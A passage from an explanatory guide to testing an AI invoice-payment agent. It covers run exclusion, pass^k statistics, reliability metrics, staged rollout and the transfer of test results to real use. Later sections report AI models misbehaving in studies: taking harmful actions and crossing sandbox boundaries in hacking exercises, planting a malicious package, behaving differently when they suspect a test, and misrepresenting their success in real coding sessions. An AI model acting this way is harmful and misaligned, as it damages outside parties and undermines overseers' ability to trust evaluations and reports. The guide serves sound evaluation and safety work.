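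3. Check the environment. Restore the machine and have a script enter the correct payments under the same conditions. If the script fails too, the environment is at fault. If it succeeds, read the bank's and the database's own logs for that night, because a brief outage may have ended.
4. Check the harness. Compare what the model asked for with what the bank received, and what the bank replied with what the model was shown. Also confirm that the payment rules were still in the model's context when it made the decision.
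5. Suspect the model if it had the right information and instructions, the harness carried out its request faithfully, and the choice was still wrong.
6. Test the explanation. Change only the suspected part, then repeat the run several times with and without the change.

Some failures have more than one cause. The double payment happened because the bank replied slowly, the harness passed on an error that didn't show whether the first payment had gone through, and the model took an avoidable risk. The developer should record all three causes.

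If the reviewer can't identify why a run went wrong, she should label the cause "unknown" and count the run as a failure. Otherwise she will be tempted to blame the test equipment for anything hard to explain.

### Excluding runs without biasing the score

A run that fails because of an infrastructure error may provide no information about the agent, so excluding it can be reasonable. But looking for such errors only among the failures can inflate the score. Suppose the agent passes 80 of 100 runs, and the developer finds a dropped connection in 10 of the 20 failures. Removing those 10 runs raises the score to 80 out of 90, or 89%. But the connection may also have dropped in runs that passed. If she keeps those runs, she gives the agent credit for coping with dropped connections and no penalty for failing to.

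In general, if the agent's success rate is *p* and the developer excludes a share *q* of its failures but none of its successes, the reported rate becomes:

*p* / (1 − *q*(1 − *p*))

With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5, this gives the same 89%. Rerunning the excluded failures until every run has a result the developer accepts has the same effect on average. The exclusion is harmless only if the error is unrelated to the agent and makes every run it affects fail, because then no successful run has the error.

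Excluding runs can also distort comparisons between agents. In the audit by Buchanan and colleagues, timeouts accounted for 68% of failures in the Claude Code harness and 18% in Gemini CLI. Imagine two agents with those shares that each pass 60 of 100 runs. If a tester dismissed every timeout as an infrastructure error, the agent in Claude Code would have 27 failures excluded and score 60 out of 73, or 82%. The one in Gemini CLI would have only 7 excluded and score 60 out of 93, or 65%. The agent that timed out more often would appear to be 17 points better, even though both passed the same number of runs.

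To prevent this, the developer should write the exclusion rule before the first run. A program should apply it to every run, passed or failed, using only the machine's logs and without access to the verdict. The developer should keep the excluded runs on file so that anyone can recalculate the score with them included.

Which failures to count depends on the purpose of the test. Yang and colleagues retry runs after temporary failures of the model provider, the container or the verifier. They count refusals, malformed output and exhausted budgets as failures, because the agent could have avoided them. That is fair for comparing models, since a provider outage has little to do with a model's ability. But if the provider goes down while the deployed invoice agent is working, the suppliers still don't get paid. The developer should therefore count a run interrupted by an outage as a failure,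 and exclude only runs affected by faults that could not occur in deployment, such as an oracle crash or a snapshot that didn't restore properly.

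## How many runs are needed and what to report

An invoice agent that fails every other night would pass a one-night test half the time, so one successful run gives little idea of how often the agent will succeed.

Running a large benchmark once has a similar weakness. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero (temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of words). Results on single tasks can be much less stable than the average. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that, of 24 tasks that passed at least once in repeated runs, only 12 passed every time.

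### Average success, pass@k and pass^k

The average success rate is the share of all runs that succeed. For *k* attempts at the same task, pass@k is the probability that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for work that has to go right every time.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) explains that if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass^k is *pᵏ*. Under the same assumptions, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, pass@5 is 99.999% but pass^5 is only 59%.

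pass@k suits work where somebody can recognise a good attempt and throw the others away, such as looking for a bug fix that passes a set of tests. The invoice agent can't throw away a payment that has reached the wrong account, so pass^k suits it better. A sensible *k* is the number of runs between one human check and the next. If the accounts staff check the payments every fifth night, an agent that succeeds on 99% of nights will give them a clean week about 95% of the time.

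The developer doesn't know *p*, but she can count *c* successes in *n* runs of a task. The usual estimate is:

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With nine successes in ten runs and *k* = 5, the estimate is C(9, 5) / C(10, 5) = 126 / 252 = 0.5, because half of the possible groups of five include the failed run. For a benchmark, the tester averages this estimate over all tasks.

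Raising the observed rate to the fifth power gives 0.59, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average. The better estimate is also rough with so few runs. Nine successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to 99.7%, which puts pass^5 between 5% and 99%.

### Steady and unsteady agents

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times on 507 tasks in five simulated businesses. The tasks included changing a hotel booking and updating an insurance claim. A program checked the final database for missing, wrong and extra changes. The table sorts the tasks into those always, sometimes and never solved, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends.

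| Model | Average success | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 | 215 | 222 |

Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but it solved only 13% in every run. GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.4, but the number of tasks it solved in every run was nearly twice as high. A company could find most of the tasks Astra fails by testing it and leave those to its staff, whereas GPT-5.4 might fail almost any task in a given run.

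The number of tasks solved in all 20 runs is a better guide than the published pass^20 figures, which raise each task's success rate to the 20th power. That method gives a task with 19 successes in 20 runs a score of 0.36 instead of 0. As a result, GPT-5.4's published pass^20 is 30.6%, although it solved only 25.2% of the tasks in all 20 runs.

Steadiness can also depend on which decision is correct. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, found that GLM-5.3-Flash was steadier on tasks where it should go ahead than on those where it should stop, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse. The invoice agent's developer should therefore calculate separate figures for paying good invoices and flagging bad ones.

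A high pass^k can also overstate how reliable an agent will be on varied tasks, because it measures repeated runs of the same task. Suppose the agent always handles nine kinds of mailbox and always fails on a tenth. Its pass^5, averaged over the ten kinds, is 90%. But if it gets one of the ten at random each night, the chance of five nights without a failure is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

### What thirty clean nights show

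If an agent fails on a share *q* of nights, the probability of *n* clean nights in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

If an agent completes *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is approximately 3/*n* for *n* above about 30. An agent that fails one night in twenty would still get through 30 nights without a failure about 21% of the time. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. At one run a night, that is ten months and more than eight years, so a developer can only establish such low rates by running many copies in a sandbox. If one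 run fails, she needs 473 runs in total to keep the bound below 1%.

A tester has to choose the number of runs in advance, or at least count all of them. If she keeps testing until she gets thirty nights in a row without a failure, even an agent that fails one night in ten will eventually reach that streak.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that conditions stay the same and that the oracle catches every failure. If the oracle misses failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is higher. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs and found that in 81% of them the agent had ended normally after changing some data. An oracle that accepted every such run would have caught only 19% of the failures. With that oracle, thirty clean nights would leave an upper bound of about 50% (9.5% / 0.19).

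Conditions can change when the developer edits a prompt or the provider updates the model. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence from one configuration may not hold for the next, so a changed agent needs new tests of whatever the change could affect. If the change could affect every payment, the count of nights without errors restarts from zero.

### Varied tasks and shared failures

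If the invoice agent processes the same mailbox 299 times without a failure, the 1% bound applies only to that mailbox. It might contain no invoices in dollars and no supplier with an ampersand in its name. The formula that Li and colleagues give for the uncertainty of an average score shows the limits of repetition. For *M* tasks with *N* runs each:

Variance = (*B* + *W*/*N*) / *M*

*B* is the variance between the tasks' true success rates, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task. Running each task more times shrinks only the *W*/*N* term, while adding tasks reduces the uncertainty from both terms.

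Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time on average, the success rates of different mailboxes have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the developer can do 200 runs. Ten mailboxes with twenty runs each give a standard error of 6.8 points for the average success rate, while two hundred mailboxes with one run each give 2.8 points. She still needs some repeats, because she can't tell from a single run whether the agent is inconsistent on a particular mailbox.

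Runs that share a machine or an outside service can also fail together. If she starts thirty copies of the agent on Tuesday night and the bank is down, all thirty fail. If the bank is up, all thirty may pass, but for outages that is one observation. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent runs with:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of runs in a batch and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of only 0.1, 300 runs in batches of 30 are equivalent to 77 independent runs. If none of the 300 failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be nearly 4% instead of 1%. The developer can't measure the correlation when nothing has failed, so she should spread the runs over several machines, days and hours, and report how many separate nights they cover.

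Ignoring such clusters can create a trend that isn't there. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. When they assumed that every event was independent, Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and after allowing for this, they could not distinguish the trend from zero.

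When the developer compares two versions of the agent, she should give both the same mailboxes and look at which results changed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* makes this comparison with McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks where the two versions differ. Suppose the old version succeeds every time on 80 of 100 mailboxes and the new one on 89. If she treats these as two separate samples, the difference could plausibly be chance (*p* ≈ 0.08). But if the new version gained 12 mailboxes and lost 3, the paired test gives *p* ≈ 0.04. She can also see which three mailboxes got worse, and she should read their logs before deploying the new version.

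### Four dimensions of reliability

A success rate doesn't measure how well an agent handles faults or how much damage its failures do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measures them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What it measures | Question for the invoice agent |
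|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have similar results, steps and costs | Does it flag the same reminder every night? |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with faults, changed formats and rephrased instructions | Does it still pay correctly after a timeout? |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its success | When it is 90% sure of a match, is it right 90% of the time? |
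| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are | Does it pay without approval, and how much? |

Three of the formulas are enough to see how the scores behave:

- Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the task's success rate. A task with five successes in five runs scores 1, one with four scores 0.36 and one with three scores 0.04. A task that fails every time also scores 1.
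- Fault robustness is the success rate with injected faults divided by the rate without them, up to a maximum of 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.
- Safety is 1 − P(violation) × the average severity of a violation, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high severity.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 question-answering tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and file handling, and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that an earlier audit had found free of errors. Each model attempted each task five times. Further runs used rephrased instructions, changed data formats and a 20% chance of a fault on each call.

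They conclude that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. On the team's public dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Part of this gap comes from the team's definition of reliability, which counts consistent failure as consistency, so the least accurate model scores 0.80 on that metric and the most accurate 0.85. A model can therefore go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything without a large rise in its score. That is reasonable for a measure meant to be independent of ability, but a company that needs its invoices paid also cares whether the agent succeeds, and pass^k would show the improvement.

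In the robustness tests, the team found that models handle technical faults well but are more sensitive to rephrased instructions. But according to the published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent would then see only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), or a fault on about 2% of all calls. High scores under such mild conditions don't contradict the much larger effects other studies found when they gave agents persistent errors or bad data.

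Li and colleagues' results, which include later models, are more encouraging. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, average success roughly doubled and the number of tasks solved in every run more than tripled. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra, average success fell, but the number of tasks solved in every run rose from 128 to 231. Progress wasn't steady, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 82 tasks in every run. Still, reliable success on at least one set of office tasks has recently improved faster than average success.

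### Why safety needs its own count

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and report safety separately. They argue that including safety in the average would hide the catastrophes of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Reporting safety separately is right, because if it were a quarter of the total, a fall in safety from 1.00 to 0.90 would lower the overall score by only 0.025, and a small gain in consistency could make up for it.

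But the safety score is also an average, so it has the same problem. The agent in their example would score 0.99, and so would an agent that made a minor mistake in 4% of runs (1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99). One model on the tracker has a rounded safety score of 1.00 even though the language-model judge found violations in about 1% of its tasks.

The sample is also too small to rule out rare disasters. Five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks make 130 runs, and even if none contained a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate would be about 2.3%. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs repeat the same tasks.

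For the invoice agent, the developer should replace the safety score with a list of events that block deployment if they happen even once, whatever the success rate. Examples are a payment to the wrong account and a payment without approval. She should report the number of events beside the number of runs, because zero events in 3,000 runs is much stronger evidence that such events are rare than zero in 30.

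### Dividing the test budget

Reading a few live runs closely can reveal kinds of failure nobody expected, such as the bank's ampersand rule or the invented phone number in the App Store experiment. Testers can measure how often known kinds of failure occur by running the agent many times in a sandbox. If the agent mishandles something that happens on 1% of nights, five nights of live runs have only a 5% chance of including it.

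Suppose the developer has €5,000. A sandbox run costs €3, and a live night costs €250, mostly for her time watching it and reading the log. If she spent everything on live nights, she would get 20, and a clean record would leave an upper bound of 14%. If she spent everything in the sandbox, she would get 1,666 runs and a bound of about 0.2%, but only for the simulated bank. A better division would be:

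| Stage | Runs | Cost | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten dangerous cases in the sandbox, 30 times each | 300 | €900 | Find unsteady decisions, such as a duplicate reminder that the agent sometimes pays |
| Watched live nights with limited permissions | 5 | €1,250 | Find where the real bank differs from the stand-in |
| Repeats after repairs to the agent and the stand-in | 300 | €900 | Confirm that each repair works and breaks nothing else |
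| Final version on new mailboxes, once each | 300 | €900 | Estimate the overall failure rate |
| Final version on watched live nights | 2 | €500 | Confirm that the bank accepts what the repaired agent sends |
| Reading every sandbox failure and a random sample of passes | – | €550 | Find causes and check the oracle |

Seven of the 907 runs are live, and they account for 35% of the cost. The dangerous cases come first because a developer shouldn't test an agent with the real bank if it sometimes pays twice in the sandbox. The last 300 mailboxes must be new because she will have adjusted the agent to handle the earlier ones. If she changes the agent again after seeing those results, she needs another new set.

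These proportions depend on her situation. If the company already has a staging copy that behaves much like the bank, she can move money from live nights to the sandbox. If the first live night shows that the stand-in is wrong, she should stop and correct it before paying for hundreds more runs.

### What the report should contain

The report should let a reader tell exactly what the developer tested and recalculate the result. It should include the harness and the computing resources because both can affect the score. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* notes that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on one benchmark in a new harness, especially after the team corrected some grading errors. Anthropic found that changing only the memory and processor settings made a 6-point difference.

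Testers should also make the outcome of each run available. An early version of Princeton University's reliability tracker used a formula that gave zero consistency to any task with mixed results, a mistake that four readers spotted. The team also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers through a file on the test machine. A final score would not have revealed either problem.

Pan and colleagues add that a count of failures needs a measure of exposure, such as hours worked, tasks completed or tool calls made. "Three failures" could describe a bad week or an excellent year. The invoice agent's report on its final version might look like this:

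| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Exact versions of the model, prompt, tools, test data and oracle, with the dates of the runs |
| Harness | Its version and settings, including retries and the rule for summarising old messages |
| Permissions | The service account, what it could read and change, and which limits were active |
| Resources | Memory, processor, network access, time limit and number of runs sharing each machine |
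| Number of runs | 300 mailboxes once each, over 12 nights on four machines, with about 4,200 invoices; two live nights |
| Result | 297 passes and one failure, in which the agent flagged a valid invoice |
| Exclusions | Two sandbox runs whose snapshot did not restore, under a rule written beforehand |
| Human interventions | None in the sandbox; on the second live night the developer renewed a login, so that night counts as a failure |
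| Cost | €5,000 for the whole test, including staff time; €3 per sandbox run |
| Uncertainty | Upper bound of 1.6% for sandbox failures if runs are independent, or 2.6% if both excluded runs count as failures; the target of 1% was not met |
| Serious side effects | On the third live night, an earlier version prepared a second payment of €4,180 after a slow reply; nobody released it |

The last entry should cover every run, including rehearsals, excluded runs and earlier versions. For each event, the developer should describe what the agent did, who or what it affected, how she found out, whether anyone could reverse it, and what she changed afterwards.

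## Whether test results carry over to deployment

The final version of the invoice agent passed 297 of its 298 valid sandbox runs. That score could be accurate and still poorly predict how the agent will perform in deployment. The company may give it invoices unlike those in the test, the model or the bank may change afterwards, and the model may behave differently when its inputs look like a test.

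### New work and changing systems

The developer's test mailboxes contain only what she thought to put in them. If the company buys a Danish competitor in January, the agent will start receiving bills in kroner from suppliers it has never seen, and the sandbox score is weak evidence of how well it will handle them.

Testing on records of real use can reduce this problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT. OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then counted them again in real conversations after the release. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method had correctly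 predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Testing with prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before predicted 7 of the 13 correctly.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts of the actual rates were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The team predicted this behavior in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the real service. Without those differences, the biggest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Testing on real inputs, such as real invoices, is therefore not enough if the test software differs from the deployed software.

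The developer can save a month of real mailboxes, along with the orders and ledger as they stood each night, and run every new version of the agent on them. Before deployment she should write down the results she expects, such as the agent flagging about one invoice in fourteen. If it flags three in fourteen for a week, either the work has changed or the test was wrong. The saved month will also go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than between models, although OpenAI was adjusting its instructions to the models during those periods.

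### Re-creating the 2026 incidents

After its models attacked real companies during hacking exercises, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to see whether other models would do the same. In one scenario, the model could solve the exercise only by going outside the permitted systems. Another AI model, the auditor, simulated the environment and the people in it. Across 150 runs, Anthropic counted how often a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. A second scenario used ordinary software and data tasks that the model could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

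| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic is unsure how far the rates apply outside the simulation. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so they might not take those actions at a real company. The auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed test. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission.

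However, Mythos 5's output also wrongly described the real incident as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's study of its own incident, recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's output describes the test as simulated, noting that some models produce the same claim in real use. This is the safer approach for a developer, but the 31% for Opus 5 shows only that the failure can happen, not how often it will happen in real use.

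### Restarting a recorded run

Anthropic's experiments on the incidents used resampling, in which researchers restart a model many times from one point in a recorded run, with and without a change to what it has seen. A second model simulates the tools' replies.

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from the point just before it committed to publishing its malicious package. The model acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of these runs, whether or not Anthropic added signs that the internet was real.

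A reminder of which systems were in scope worked better, but the effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last text in its context, in 55% after one more turn of work and in 40% after three. It never stopped without a reminder. An invoice agent reads its instructions at the start of the night and may make its last payment hundreds of steps later. Its harness should repeat the payment rules just before each payment, and the payment function should enforce them in case the agent doesn't follow them.

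Resampling can also have a new model continue an old model's run. From that point in the Mythos 5 run, Opus 5 held back on the next turn every time, while Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time. But in a run by Anthropic's internal research model, Opus 5 almost never held back. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the new model starts from a history of actions it might never have taken, and may continue them. Resampling is therefore much better for finding causes than for predicting how often a model will fail.

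Järviniemi and colleagues used a similar method on the run in which Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code past a real developer. They edited the harness's summary of the earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was real and had nothing to do with the test. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually agreed that an attack would harm a real person, but when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Asking the invoice agent whether it would ever pay a bill twice is therefore no substitute for testing it on a task where it could.

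### What test awareness implies

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such test awareness, a model's suspicion or recognition that it is being tested, weakens the evidence from good behaviour in these tests, because the model may have behaved well partly for that reason. The figure doesn't show that the model behaves worse at other times. The model may have considered the possibility without believing it, and a model that believes it is in a test may still act as it would anyway.

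Studies of that last step disagree. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that reasoning models' statements about being in a test have little effect on what they do, and another that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

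*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect in a small experiment on Fable 5.2, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. The task had a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. According to peralice, the result is tentative because the work took a couple of days and covers one task. The result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line also hints at what the test measures.

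Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found that test awareness was linked to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed the results. The direction of the change matters, since a model may behave well because it is in a test or badly because it thinks nothing there has consequences (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026).

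The same uncertainty makes it hard to say how much newer models have improved. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behave better because of better training or because of test awareness. In AISI's restarted runs, Opus 5.5 never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of those results because it recognised the simulation too often.

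*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates the causes of suspicion, which is useful for the invoice agent. Some tasks are suspicious in themselves, such as hiding a fraud from the auditors. Paying invoices is ordinary work, so any suspicion is more likely to come from the environment, for instance if every amount is round and every supplier has an invented web address. In the ChatGPT study, a model asked to spot tests labelled at least 98.9% of the runs in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of those that Williams and colleagues had rebuilt from real ones.

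The developer can also run the agent on the same mailboxes with and without a sentence saying that this is a test. If the end states differ, the sandbox score is a poor predictor of behavior in deployment, but even if they match, she still needs evidence from real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of them.

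### Four stages of exposure

The safest way to collect evidence from real work is to increase the agent's permissions gradually. A plan for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Stage | Entry condition | Stop condition | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading only:** the agent reads the real mailbox, orders and ledger, and logs which order each invoice matches | No payment to a wrong account in the final sandbox runs; its account can't change anything | It tries to change a record or contacts an unlisted address | Disable the account; there are no records to repair |
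| **Proposing:** it lists the payments and flags it would make, while the staff do the work as usual | Ten nights in which it read every invoice, with an explanation for each mismatch | It proposes a payment to a wrong account or a second payment for one invoice | Discard the list and return to reading only |
| **A few reversible cases:** it schedules up to five payments a night, each under €500, for release two working days later | Thirty nights of proposals without a wrong payment; a sandbox failure rate shown to be below 1% | Any wrong payment, or one that the staff can't cancel in time | Disable the account, cancel pending payments and return to proposing |
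| **Wider unattended use:** it schedules all payments up to €10,000 and requests approval for larger ones | 300 correct payments in the previous stage; a successful test of the alarms at night | A wrong payment, a missing morning report or twice the usual share of flags | Disable the account, cancel what the bank hasn't sent, pay the remaining invoices by hand and return to a few cases |

The thresholds are examples, and a company should set its own based on how much a mistake would cost. The agent missed its 1% target in the last test, but this needn't delay the first two stages because the agent can't pay anyone during them. At five payments a night, the third stage takes at least 60 nights.

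During the proposing stage, the staff should record their own decisions before they open the agent's list. Otherwise they may copy its mistakes, and their decisions will seem to match the agent's more often than they really do. When the staff and the agent disagree, an accountant should decide which decision was right, since the mistake will sometimes be the staff's.

Having the agent only propose payments also leaves some failures untested. Until it schedules real payments, it never waits for a slow reply from the bank, and the ledger it reads the next night contains the staff's payments instead of its own. Limiting payments to small amounts doesn't protect against a supplier with a fraudulent new bank account, so the developer should exclude recently changed accounts from the third stage and keep testing them in the sandbox.

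Before the third stage, the staff should practise the full rollback, including comparing the agent's log with the bank's records. They should also process a night's invoices by hand every few months, so that they remember how and can take over from the agent at short notice.

### From incidents to new tests

Anthropic has made its re-creations a standard part of testing before release. It had not previously tested models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

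If the invoice agent pays a bill twice one night, the developer should recreate that night's mailbox, ledger and bank replies in a test, and run the version that made the mistake. If the mistake never recurs, the test probably lacks whatever caused it, and a pass by the repaired version is weak evidence that the repair worked. If it recurs in three of twenty runs, she needs to run the repaired version many more than twenty times to show that the repair worked. She should then vary the supplier, amount and timing to check that the repair covers more than one case, and hold back some variations for testing the finished agent.

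Anthropic simulated the attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's eight production models attacked in the simulation, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. The scenario could therefore at least detect the behaviour. Without that second result, the lack of attacks by the production models could have meant only that the scenario was incapable of producing one.

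### Changes that call for another run

Fable 5.1 and 5.2 responded very differently to one added line, which is a good reason to test again after changing either the model or the prompt. The amount of testing depends on what the change can affect:

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New model, or an update by its provider | The full set of end-to-end tests, then the proposing stage |
| New prompt, or new rules for summarising old messages | The full sandbox set, including runs of a whole night |
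| New or altered tool | The tool's own tests, then end-to-end runs that use it, with injected faults; the full set if it can move money |
| Added or removed permission | The containment check, then unattended runs under the real service account |
| Change at the bank or in the accounting program | A comparison of the stand-in with the real service, then end-to-end runs and a watched live night |
| New layout for the page where staff read the report | Ordinary software tests, if the agent never reads that page |

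The developer should also repeat the test after removing a permission, because the agent may look for another way to finish its work. Providers can change a service without telling the customer, so the developer should use a fixed model version where possible and run the test on a small set of mailboxes every week.

A small drop in a test score can be a warning even when it could be due to chance. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with practice at accepting that some tasks were impossible and one without. The version without this training scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen before. Staff found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the training a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor alignment.

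### A deployment checklist

The checklist by Huo and colleagues covers much of this process in ten questions:

- **Before deployment:** Does the organisation record trajectories, know the likely failures in its field, and have measurable acceptance criteria? Has it run the whole agent in a staging copy? Has it arranged human oversight and a way to roll back?
- **Early deployment:** Does it monitor trajectories, collect users' reports of failures, and step in when a run goes wrong?
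- **Later use:** Does it turn lessons from past runs into reusable knowledge, and does it measure how thorough its testing is?

The first group of questions is the most useful. A team that can't answer them isn't ready to give an agent access to payments. Linking each user's report to the matching trajectory is also good advice, because it provides the material for a new test.

Huo and colleagues suggest that when a task fails, the organisation should try to help the agent recover before rolling back or escalating, for example by asking it to reflect and try again. This recommendation needs changing for an agent that handles money. After an unclear payment error, the harness should check with the bank before any retry, and stop if it can't establish what happened.

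Huo and colleagues also suggest updating the agent's prompt, memory or tools with lessons from earlier runs, then checking that the agent does better on similar tasks. But a note that helps with late invoices could also make the agent too quick to pay when it receives a reminder, so the developer should treat each update as a new version and test unrelated cases as well. They list who audits an agent's changes to its own behaviour as an open problem.

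The checklist has no question about what the agent's account can do, which changes require another end-to-end run, or whether the model behaves differently in tests. Organisations that use it are also asked to report how thorough their testing is, although its creators acknowledge that no accepted measure exists. The invoice agent's developer can instead list which kinds of invoice, fault and permission she has and hasn't tested.
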